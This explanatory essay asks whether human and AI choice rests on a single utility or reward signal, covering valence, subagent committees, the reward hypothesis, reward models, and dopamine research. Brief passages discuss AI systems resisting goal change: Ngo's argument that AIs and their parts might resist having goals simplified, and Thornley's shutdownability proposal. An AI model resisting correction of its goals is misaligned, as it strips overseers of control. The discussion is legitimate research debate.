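| C or A | how nice the set is on average | 4 and 6 | A |

A single number settles each choice, but the three choices form a circle, so no utility function fits them.

As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had run this exact experiment. He based his guess on a similar case in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. One reader couldn't see why anyone would choose C over B, since the winner could throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of dividing the set, especially if all 15 plates had the same design and most were chipped. The reader asked why those people wouldn't also choose A over B. Byrnes suggested that seeing the same five lovely plates in both offers might give them the idea of dividing B. The circle therefore depends on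 different offers prompting different thoughts, which is plausible but would need an experiment to confirm.

The same problem arises with only two options, since the person prefers the gym to television when they think of getting fit but not when they think of the cold. We could keep the utility function by counting the two thoughts about the gym as different outcomes, each with its own utility. The choices would then be consistent, but the function would no longer show whether the person prefers the gym to television, which is what we wanted to know.

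A final comparison can also produce inconsistent choices because of its inputs. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* summarises a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who describes three systems in the brain that value options. One values actions by predicting their consequences, another values them by how well they have worked before, and the third has inborn tendencies to approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. According to Muehlhauser, all three feed a single circuit that makes the final choice.

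Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, then finds out that the cheese is poisoned. The planning system now gives the lever −5, but the habit system still gives it +4. If the circuit adds these, the total is −1 and the rat leaves the lever alone. If distraction halves the planning system's influence, the total is −2.5 + 4 = 1.5 and the rat presses. Dayan argues that the systems can favour different choices even if they all serve the same underlying utilities.

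Muehlhauser hoped that the planning system alone might contain something like a person's true utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, suspected that this answer was too convenient, because love and friendship might turn out to be in the other two systems. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine, or whether the planning system uses a coherent utility function.

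If the prize winner would pay a pound for each swap, their circular preferences could take them from A to B to C and back to A, leaving them with the same plates and three pounds less. Byrnes thinks that intelligent people who notice such a circle tend to revise their preferences to remove it, because they also want to stop working against themselves. He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, but fewer of them the more they think. On this view, people's choices may come closer to fitting a utility function as they reflect, even though the signal behind those choices isn't one.

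### Drives that trade and drives that veto

Conversely, a mind with several drives will make choices that fit a single utility function if it trades them off at fixed rates. Suppose one unit of health always counts as much as two units of comfort. Television, with 5 for comfort and −2 for health, is worth 5 − 4 = 1. The gym, with −3 for comfort and 4 for health, is worth −3 + 8 = 5. A coin toss between them is worth 3, whether we average the totals or average each drive's scores before weighting and adding them. These preferences meet all four axioms, so someone who saw only the person's choices couldn't tell that two drives were involved.

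In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The members' preferences and the group's must all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. If the members are the motives within one individual and hunger changes their weights, an observer can keep a single utility function only by including hunger in the description of the outcome.

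Drives that can veto a change behave differently. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes a committee that must agree unanimously before it swaps one pizza for another. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, but both will accept a swap from plain cheese to either topping. Once the committee has one of the toppings, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap to the other, so the committee keeps the pizza it has.

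Keeping either pizza is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would swap them back and forth for nothing, and would choose whichever one was made even slightly better. This committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it ranks some pairs of options but not others. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can take its money by leading it through a series of trades back to where it started.

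Wentworth shows that any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, including preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, can come from a committee of this kind. Each member gives every option a number, and the committee accepts a swap only if nobody's number goes down. If comfort and health each had a veto, a person on the sofa would stay there because going to the gym would lower the comfort score, and a person at the gym would stay there because going to the sofa would lower the health score. The mice that went on eating or drinking behaved a little like this, although they did switch eventually.

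He thinks markets work in a similar way. A market's choices depend on which traders have the money, and that depends on their past trades, so in general the market as a whole has no utility function. He suspects people are like this too. If a future AI could read a person's values from a complete brain scan, he would bet on it finding several optimisers negotiating rather than one.

### Would the committee sign a contract?

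Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth wrote that he had been wrong. Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, had persuaded him that a committee with gaps in its preferences can do better by agreeing to fill them. The post's example has two people called John and David, who give pizzas these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
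| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But when they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and when they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes the swap.

They could sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up a veto. Suppose the contract moves them from mushroom to anchovy an extra 10% of the time, and from anchovy to pepperoni an extra 10% of the time. John loses 0.1 on the first swap and gains 0.2 on the second. David gains 0.2 on the first and loses 0.1 on the second. Each ends up 0.1 better off, and they have anchovy as often as before.

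If the second swap happened an extra 30% of the time, David would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, so he wouldn't sign. The contract therefore decides at random when each veto lapses, with the odds set to keep the two swaps equally common. Wentworth argues that a committee can make a gain of this kind whenever it prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. He concludes that the members will keep making contracts until one utility function describes the whole committee.

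The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees. He has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences to make them easier to shut down, which works only if those preferences stay incomplete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the common claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. People often cite theorems in support of this claim, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Thornley argues that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not address whether agents with other preferences are liable to pursue such strategies. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

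Thornley's comment on *Why Not Subagents?* applies this to the pizzas. The committee needs a contract only because it short-sightedly refuses any swap that a member dislikes. An agent that foresaw both offers could take the anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni, without ranking anchovy against mushroom. It would also need a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it had already turned down, so that if it gave up pepperoni for anchovy, it wouldn't then accept mushroom. With this rule, it can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid the bad outcome.

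An agent that can't foresee the offers will sometimes miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth acknowledges that his committee members are oddly inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they swap pizzas but plan for it when they sign contracts. He suggests that a designer or evolution might do the planning for them.

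That is a reasonable answer for animals. Natural selection could remove gaps that made an animal lose food or safety, even if the animal never noticed them. But it would remove only gaps that reduced reproduction enough to matter, and a gap between the gym and a café has probably not affected how many descendants anyone has.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, has another reason to doubt that an agent's goals will merge into one. In 2025 he outlined a theory in which an intelligent agent is a coalition of cooperating parts with their own goals. His essay *Coalitional agency* starts from Nick Bostrom's observation that an agent usually has reason to protect its goals, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Ngo uses this to explain why AIs might resist having their goals simplified into one. By the same reasoning, each part of an agent has a motive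 to resist a merger that would leave it with little influence.

A coalition could break the independence axiom for the sake of fairness. Suppose it considers the gym and television equally good, but prefers a coin toss between them because each drive then gets a chance. This violates independence, which implies that if two outcomes are equally good, every gamble between them is equally good too. A critic argued that such a coalition would be unstable, because its parts might choose a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that this would be a very bad deal for them. If the leader gets 10 and the other part gets nothing, each can expect 5 on average before the choice is made, so both would prefer a compromise worth 7 to each. He conceded that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, and that his idea needs much more mathematics before it is a proper theory.

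### Choosing without ranking

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Suppose a person thinks hard about the gym and the café and can't say which would be better. The gym then offers a free towel. If the two had been equal, the towel would now make the gym better. Often the person still can't say which is better, so the options weren't equal.

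A utility function can't represent this. If neither option gets a higher number, both must get the same number, so the towel has to break the tie.

Raz thought such a person could still choose, and without being irrational. Their reasons make both the gym and the café worth choosing but don't settle which, so the person simply goes to one. Ruth Chang agrees that two options can fail to be equal without either being better, but she thinks we can often still compare them. She says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She also holds that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes her example of a stick and a billiard ball, which we can compare by mass or by length but not in general.

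None of this counts against a choice signal. On Byrnes's account, the thought of the café might have a higher valence simply because the person is picturing the cake, and that would be enough to make them go. The signal can therefore settle a choice that the person's judgement leaves open, so a higher valence wouldn't show that the person thought the café was better.

The flatmate who records choices may see the person go to the café and write down that they prefer it. But that choice alone doesn't show whether the person had ranked the options at all. To find out, the flatmate would have to vary the offer, for example by adding the towel, and see whether such a small improvement reliably changed the choice.

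### One reward for many goals

In artificial intelligence, the dispute about a single number concerns the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton also claimed that the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

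Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents usually have several conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar could represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some good compromises don't get the highest score under any set of weights.

Suppose a person can spend a week in one of three ways. One gives 10 units of health and no company, another gives 10 units of company and no health, and a balanced week gives 4 of each. If each week's score is a weighted sum of health and company, with weights that add up to 1, the balanced week scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. The balanced week therefore never scores highest, whatever the weights, although many people would prefer it.

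This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a scalar needn't be a weighted sum. If the agent receives the product of health and company at the end of the week, it gets 16 for the balanced week and nothing for the others. Byrnes's formula with logarithms favours balance in the same way.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. Suppose an automatic taxi must put safety first, so that no time saved can justify any extra risk of a crash. If its designer scores a crash at −1,000,000 and each minute of travel at −1, the taxi would accept an extra crash risk of up to 60 in a million to save an hour. A larger penalty reduces this figure but never brings it to zero.

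The taxi's strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences need a reward with two ordered components, and show that the best policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the scalar case. So a designer who wants strict priority can have it. People rarely want it, though, since putting safety strictly above everything else would make it hard to justify even small risks, such as walking to the gym.

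Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent. Each new experience then earns whatever it adds to the utility of the agent's history. But an agent would need a perfect memory to work this out, and in most reinforcement learning the reward depends only on the latest experience. For that, preferences have to meet a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Together the five conditions are equivalent to the existence of a reward and a discount factor such that

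utility(experience, then future) = reward(experience) + γ(experience) × utility(future).

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the experience. Suppose that an evening at the café is worth 10 and an evening of television 6. If a bus journey with a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9 comes first, the café is worth 8 and television 4.4, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6. A γ of 0 would close the gap, but no γ in this range would put television ahead.

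A person who likes variety violates this condition. They prefer television after a night at the gym and the gym after a night of television, so their preference for the second evening depends on the first. Including last night's activity in the description of tonight's situation solves the problem, because the reward for television can then be high after the gym and low after television.

Some goals break the earlier axioms, and that remedy doesn't help. Suppose a person wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that the average effect on their health isn't negative.

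| | Enjoyment | Health | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 6 | −2 | no |
| Walk | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Coin toss between television and the gym | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Coin toss between a walk and the gym | 1.5 | 1 | yes |

The gym gives no enjoyment and 2 units of health. The person prefers a walk to television, because television alone isn't allowed. But when both options carry an even chance of the gym instead, they prefer the gamble with television. This violates the independence axiom, so no scalar reward can represent the goal.

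*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar view about animals. Having many drives isn't a problem for the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into one scalar, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, and any change in their weights can be treated as part of the situation. The difficulty comes from drives that set a minimum to be met. But if the minimum applies to each outcome separately, a utility function can give 1 to outcomes that meet it and 0 to the rest. The preference between television and a walk reverses because the minimum there applies to the average.

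Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may contain something like a common currency, but object that its exchange rates change when the animal is hungry or thirsty. A scalar reward can allow for that if it depends on hunger and thirst. Their practical arguments are better, though neither requires a goal that a scalar reward couldn't express. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change, and it can explain a bad decision by showing how it traded one objective against another.

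The result in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also depends on how one interprets "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a preference between possible histories, and that one policy is better than another if the agent eventually prefers its results and never changes back. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. It adds that much of the history of rewards has more to do with what they make it possible to compute than with what they can express.

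Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, so someone with consistent goals may still choose badly. This reply protects their theorem, but it also means we can't use the theorem to determine whether the signal behind those bad choices is a utility function.

### Where a language model's rewards merge

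Developers commonly train a language model by first asking people to compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices, and it gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Fitting the reward model therefore merges different people's values before the language model learns anything from them.

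*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose that two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. As in Condorcet's paradox, this can happen even if everybody is consistent. In the usual formula,

chance of preferring 1 to 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of 1 − score of 2))),

so a chance of two-thirds requires a difference in scores of about 0.69. Going once round the circle, the three differences should add up to about 2.08. But the differences between any three numbers add up to zero when they go round in a circle. The best that the reward model can do here is to give all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split every time. A cruder reward model that couldn't tell some of the responses apart might hide the circle, but it would make other mistakes for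 that reason.

Information also disappears earlier, when people give their answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the procedure is flawed from the start because the people who supply the data generally have to pick one of two responses and can't say that the two are incomparable. An "equally good" button wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Raz's argument about small improvements shows that incomparable options aren't equal.

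A developer may also have several rewards for the same response, such as one for correctness and one for tone, and can merge them at different steps. Some training methods rescale the scores of responses to the same prompt by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Suppose each of two responses can earn 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for tone. If the first response wins only on correctness, the totals are 1 and 0, and if it wins on both, they are 2 and 0. Both pairs of totals rescale to +1 and −1, so when the developer adds the rewards first, winning on both counts no more than winning on one. If the developer rescales each reward separately before adding them, winning on both gives +2 and −2.

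The rewards must eventually be combined if they are to train the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), because an update can't make a parameter both larger and smaller. But this happens during training. When the finished model writes a response, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, and it doesn't have to calculate the combined reward that the developer used. Its choices needn't fit a utility function either. Like the person invited to the freezing gym, it may favour a plan under one description and reject it under another.

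## Is the signal a reward?

In textbook reinforcement learning, rewards train the agent and values guide its choices. Byrnes's valence does both. It determines whether a person keeps the thought of going to the gym, and it changes how readily that thought comes to mind next time. A good name for the signal should therefore suit both choosing and learning. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) calls a similar difficulty the puzzle of reward. Whatever plays the part of reward in people has to supply the updates that drive learning, which suggests something simple, but it also has to be something people aim at.

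Other proposed names for the signal include reinforcement, valence, affect and prior preference. Some disputes over these names are only about the word, because both sides expect the same behaviour and the same brain recordings. Experiments could settle others.

### Sennesh's two objections

Byrnes has argued about the word with his friend Eli Sennesh, the neuroscientist who asked Shenhav about brains with several objectives. Byrnes summarised the argument in his notes, but warned that Sennesh wouldn't necessarily endorse the summary. In it, Sennesh objects to saying that the brain does reinforcement learning for two reasons. The term suggests that reward is something in the environment, when the brain constructs it from internal signals. It also suggests that people maximise a discounted sum of future rewards.

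Byrnes has two reasons for keeping the term "reinforcement learning" when describing the brain. He thinks that if someone published the brain's algorithms as code, everyone in AI would call them reinforcement learning and use them on reinforcement learning problems. Psychologists also used the term long before AI researchers did. In its broad sense, it covers anything that works like Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which animals come to repeat actions that had satisfying results. Byrnes accepts that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning if the term means only the algorithms AI researchers currently publish under that name.

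He decided he should say "the brain's Bellman-solving system" when talking to Sennesh. The Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as its reward plus the usually discounted value of the next situation. If the new label satisfies Sennesh, their dispute is mostly about words.

Sennesh himself goes further. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1* (2025) reports his slogan, "abolish the value function". He objected to treating reward as supplied by the environment alone, because a model of an animal has to include its internal state. He also proposed that animals minimise their distance from an optimal trajectory instead of maximising a substance called reward. Replacing a maximum with a minimum changes nothing by itself, and Keramati and Gutkin already define reward as progress towards a set point. His proposal differs in letting the target move, whereas a set point is usually fixed. A person's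 blood pressure should rise during exercise, for example, so a brain that held it at its resting level would be making a mistake.

According to Sensorimotor AI (2026), Sennesh said at the last debate in the series that it is a mistake to treat living things as maximising reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that some function describes a coherent agent, but not how to find that function or how a brain would implement it. Sennesh wants theorists to name quantities with physical units, so that experimenters know what to measure. Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning, answered that engineers have built value functions with astonishing success, and that these functions explain both learning and choice.

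Sennesh also doubts that the usual experiments can settle the matter. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Eli Sennesh talks about bridging predictive coding and NeuroAI*, he says researchers can't test a theory about something their experiment holds fixed. An experiment in which a monkey sits in a chair with its head still and moves its eyes for juice can show which juice the monkey prefers, but not why it would look for juice at all instead of doing something else. Lowet acknowledged the problem, but said nobody had yet devised an experiment that would test such questions in an animal.

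### The tenth doughnut

Slime Mold Time Mold's complaint about reward resembles Sennesh's objection about the environment. They argue that nothing is always rewarding. The first doughnut after a long day at work is rewarding, but by the tenth, doughnuts start to feel like a punishment.

Byrnes replies that this counts only against the idea that reward is something in the outside world. If reward is a signal in the brain, it can be high for eating a doughnut when hungry and low for eating one when full. He finds this no more paradoxical than chocolate doughnuts tasting good and mud doughnuts tasting bad.

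*The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) supports him. It argues that food and drink are reinforcing because of signals that arise inside the body after swallowing and depend on the body's current state. Earlier signals help the animal learn and plan, but they don't sustain reinforcement by themselves. This fits poorly with McFarland's finding that thirsty animals didn't learn to work a key that sent water straight to the stomach, but both accounts place the reward inside the animal.

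Sutton and Barto's textbook also allows for this, because it treats whatever computes the reward as outside the agent, even if it is inside the animal's body. So the objection about the environment is mostly about wording. There would be a real disagreement only if someone claimed that a doughnut gives the same reward whatever state the eater is in, and neither Byrnes nor Sennesh believes that.

But Byrnes's reply lets a theorist assign any rewards to eating the first doughnut and the tenth, so the theorist can choose them afterwards to fit whatever the person did. To avoid this, the theorist needs a rule for predicting at which doughnut the signal will turn negative. Keramati and Gutkin's distance formula is such a rule, at least for needs that the body regulates.

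### A sum of rewards or a rate

Sennesh's objection to discounting is easier to test. Suppose an animal can make one-minute trips to a near bush, each yielding 1 unit of food, or three-minute trips to a far bush, each yielding 4. The far bush yields about 1.33 units a minute, so an animal that maximises its average intake goes there. An animal that halves the value of food for every minute of delay goes to the near bush, because it values endless trips there at 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 and endless trips to the far bush at 4 × (0.125 + 0.016 + …), or about 0.57.

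If the animal discounted value by only a tenth for each minute, the far bush would be worth more to it, at about 10.8 against 9. An experimenter could therefore distinguish an animal that maximises its average from one that discounts steeply, but not always from one that discounts slightly.

*Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that in many decisions animals optimise a "global capture rate", which is rewards minus costs, divided by time. At the final debate, Sennesh proposed that in foraging the basal ganglia estimate this rate as net energy gained per unit of time. When Hadi pointed out that this sounded like the value function he had just rejected, Sennesh cheerfully admitted to hypocrisy. He doesn't mind the brain having a critic, the part of a learner that estimates how well things are going, as long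 as the critic's output has a physical meaning.

He also disputes where the comparison takes place. In *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that a reward centre in the midbrain compares all needs and broadcasts the result. Such a broadcast wouldn't indicate which need it concerned. They suggest that the brain instead tracks how far each bodily variable is from its operating point, the level at which the body can respond most effectively to a change. It then multiplies each distance by the gain, or how steeply the body responds to a change in that variable.

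Suppose a person's temperature is 1 unit from its operating point with a gain of 3, and their blood sugar is 2 units away with a gain of 1. Multiplying distance by gain gives 3 for temperature and 2 for blood sugar, so temperature is the more pressing need. Sennesh and colleagues say that the brain could add, subtract and compare different needs in this way. They describe movement towards an operating point as a "reward" and movement away as a "cost". They therefore keep a common scale but reject a separate mechanism for reward.

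This part of the dispute is factual rather than verbal. Byrnes thinks that the calculation draws on systems all over the brain but that the resulting signal comes from one place. If he is right, damage there should affect every kind of motivated choice. If the comparison is spread across many networks, damage to any one of them should do less harm, or affect some needs more than others.

Nearly all the debaters, including Lowet, estimated that standard reinforcement learning explains only 10 to 20% of biological behaviour. Anne Collins, one of the debaters, warned that engineers, researchers who study behaviour and neuroscientists mean somewhat different things by "reinforcement learning", so they often misunderstand one another. Byrnes uses the term much more broadly than the debaters did, so their low estimates don't refute him.

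### Partly a reward and partly a value

Byrnes prefers to keep the word "reward", but he doesn't think his signal matches the textbook definition. He regards the learned guess of valence as roughly the brain's value function and the actual valence as roughly its reward. The way the guess becomes the actual valence explains why he calls the signal a "funny mixture" of the two.

When a person on the sofa considers going to the gym, the final signal is mostly the learned guess passed on unchanged, so it works like a value. The signal is much more like a reward when a hungry person bites into a sandwich, because hardwired circuits then override the guess.

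A textbook reinforcement learning agent uses reward to correct its value estimates, while the cortex in Byrnes's model can learn from a signal that was mostly a guess. The word "reward" therefore fits the signal's role in learning better than its role in choosing, and the reverse is true of "value".

Talking about a reward function draws attention to something designers have to write, which is one reason to keep using the term. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers who combine neuroscience with AI study the learning algorithm and neglect the reward function. He wants to know what kind of reward function would produce an AI that cares about people's welfare.

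A single reward can also fail when it has to serve two purposes, and *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The bird has to learn which notes are right, and it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food. Suppose better songs earn more reward, but the bird's first songs earn only 1 and foraging earns 5. The bird goes foraging and never learns to sing. If practice instead earns 6 however the song sounds, the bird practises all day but never learns which notes are right.

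Two rewards would solve this, one training the notes and the other affecting how the bird spends its time. This fits Byrnes's view that the brain has narrower learning systems alongside the main one. It also means "the brain's reward" is ambiguous unless we say which decisions it trains.

### Does the agent want its reward?

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. In his view, rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens processes such as recognising rubbish and looking for more. He thinks people are wrong to imagine that the designer is telling the robot how good tidiness is.

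Turner expects that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also denies that reward is a kind of utility function, because a utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other.

Suppose a designer sets a robot's reward at 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts away and 100 for pressing a red button, but the robot never presses the button during training. If these numbers were the robot's utility function, it would much prefer pressing the button to putting away a piece of rubbish. But the reward of 100 never affected the robot, so it may keep tidying with no inclination to press the button.

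On Turner's account, "reinforcement" would be a better name than "reward" because it describes an effect on the learner. The psychologist Norman White made a related distinction in his 1989 paper "Reward or reinforcement: what's the difference?" A reinforcer strengthens an animal's tendency to respond to certain cues in a certain way, while a reward attracts the animal. But "reinforcement" covers only the training job, not what makes the person get off the sofa tonight.

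The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument is strongest for agents that plan. The game-playing program MuZero learns to predict rewards, then searches through possible moves and favours those with the highest predicted return. If a planner like this predicted 100 points for the red button, it would head for the button even if it had never pressed it.

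Part of this dispute is verbal, because "reinforcement learning maximises reward" can describe either the training or the trained agent. A training procedure can search for behaviour that earns a lot of reward and still produce an agent that never thinks about reward. The remaining disagreement, which experiments can test, is about what particular agents do when reward is separated from the things that used to produce it, as with the red button.

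In Byrnes's model, the person resembles a planner because they evaluate an imagined plan before acting. But they are thinking about being fit, and the valence determines whether they keep that thought. They needn't want a high valence, just as a thermostat's owner needn't want a particular voltage in the wires. Someone could come to want the signal, for instance by learning that a drug makes every thought more appealing, but that would be another thought with its own valence.

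Shizgal and Conover's rats worked for current delivered straight to the brain, which suggests that they wanted the signal itself. Turner could answer that the current strengthened their habit of going to the spout. We can't tell which explanation is right by watching a trained rat go back for more.

### Dopamine, wanting and liking

The best-known recordings of dopamine neurons suggest that dopamine, often called the brain's reward signal, tracks how reward compares with what the animal expected. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. After the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped when it was due.

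This is how the prediction error behaves in reinforcement learning. Leaving out discounting,

error = reward + new value − old value.

Suppose the juice is worth 1. When the cue appears, the animal's estimate rises from 0 to 1 and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the expected juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The expected juice is still worth 1, so a signal that is 0 when the juice arrives can't be the reward in the textbook sense.

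A prediction error could still help with choosing. In the earlier example, the thought of television had a valence of 2 and the thought of getting fit at the gym had a valence of 3.2. If these are the brain's values and no reward arrives in between, switching from the first thought to the second produces an error of 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. A positive error would mean that the new thought is better than the old one, and Byrnes says the brain implicitly makes this comparison.

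Valence and error should differ afterwards, though. If the person keeps thinking about the gym for ten seconds, its value stays at 3.2 but the error falls to zero, because nothing has changed. Recordings during a sustained thought could therefore help show whether a group of dopamine neurons carries the level of valence or only changes in it.

Kent Berridge, who studied the salt-starved rats described earlier with Robinson, thinks dopamine does more than support learning. He separates "liking", the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. Researchers judge liking from facial reactions, such as rats licking their lips when they taste something sweet. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine no longer seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder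 for sugar without showing more signs of pleasure.

These findings count against calling dopamine a pleasure signal. They also make it harder to argue that dopamine is only a training signal. A pure training signal would change behaviour gradually, after new experiences, whereas a wanting signal would change it at once. How attractive the lever was to the salt-starved rats did change at once, although that experiment alone doesn't show that dopamine was responsible.

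"Reward" can therefore refer to pleasure, wanting or the effect on future behaviour, and experiments can separate the three. Someone who says the gym is rewarding might mean that they enjoy it, feel drawn to it, or become more likely to return after each visit. The choice signal is closest to wanting, because it has to prompt the person to act before they feel any pleasure from the result.

### Valence as a scale of goodness

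Byrnes's term, valence, has a history in emotion research, where it means the good or bad side of a feeling. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) gives it roles in both choosing and learning. When people imagine different options, they respond to each with a valence and generally choose the option with the most positive one, provided it doesn't conflict with their existing goals. If the outcome produces a more positive valence than they expected, an error signal raises the value they attach to outcomes of that sort.

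In this account, valence helps to produce the error but is not the error itself. It is present when someone imagines an evening at the gym and again when they are there, and the difference between the two valences drives learning. "Valence" is therefore a more flexible word than "reward", which suggests that something has already happened.

Carruthers prefers to call valence a common scale instead of a common currency. Largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so he thinks there are two kinds of magnitude that can be traded off against each other, not a single line from negative through zero to positive. Suppose the gym has 6 units of good and 5 of bad, and television has 2 and 1. Both have a net score of +1, but a brain that keeps the magnitudes separate could respond very differently to them. If a person found the gym much more agitating to think about than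 television, the net score alone wouldn't explain why.

Philosophers also disagree about what valence is. Carruthers thinks it represents value, meaning how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. Imperativists think it is a command. In the version Carruthers discusses most, a pleasant experience contains the command "more of this!" and an unpleasant one "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself.

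Carruthers objects that if this kind of valence lies behind every decision, people always act to secure experiences for themselves. Someone who visits a friend in hospital would be doing it to get a certain feeling. The command could instead be to do something in the world, such as get away from an approaching bear. But fear already triggers an urge to run, and he cites evidence that such urges arise separately from valence.

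Carruthers admits that neither side has a strong advantage in explaining how valence leads to a choice. The brain could select the option with the highest value or act on the strongest command, and an observer might see the same behaviour either way. His better argument is that valence reliably carries information about what is good for the organism, which explains why it is useful for deciding and learning. A command would at least have to carry that information too. An imperativist could accept this and say that valence both commands and informs. Much of the remaining disagreement would then be about what to call it.

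### Anticipated feeling

Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis holds that people act because they expect to feel better or to avoid feeling worse. On this account, the brain represents a few possible outcomes, how each would feel, and what the person could do to make each outcome more or less likely. Behaviour then moves towards the outcomes that would feel better. What we call a goal emerges from this process rather than preceding it.

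Shenhav uses "affect" for a continuous quality of good or bad that accompanies every perception, including the nearly neutral ones that fill most of the day. He also thinks that people predict their feelings better than psychologists usually assume. Their mistakes are more often about what will happen, as when parents looking forward to a holiday forget that they will still have to get the children ready every morning.

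Shenhav's laboratory has some evidence that unpleasant prospects matter more than pleasant ones. Hadi describes a study in which Shenhav's student Skyler asked people to list their goals for the coming day, how they expected to feel about the results, and how they would feel if they didn't pursue each goal. How bad people expected to feel about not pursuing a goal predicted their behavior better than how good they expected to feel about the results. For someone deciding whether to go to the gym, the prospect of feeling guilty on the sofa may therefore matter more than the prospect of being fit. But the study relies on self-reported feelings and can't by itself show that those feelings cause the choice.

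At the talk in March 2026, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could simply say that the goal is to maximise affect at every point. Shenhav agreed in part, saying that his theory is not a radical departure for anyone who already believes in a single value function. But he thought that standard reinforcement learning relies on fixed goals and on action values that the agent has worked out in advance. In everyday life, such an agent would need to know every action that might ever be valuable, which he called the problem of omniscience.

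Cao asked Shenhav whether his theory needed the same complete knowledge of outcomes. Shenhav said it didn't, because the brain works only with the outcomes that perception currently makes available. He compared this to model predictive control, a technique used in self-driving cars, in which the controller predicts a short way ahead, picks the best action, and then repeats the process with new information.

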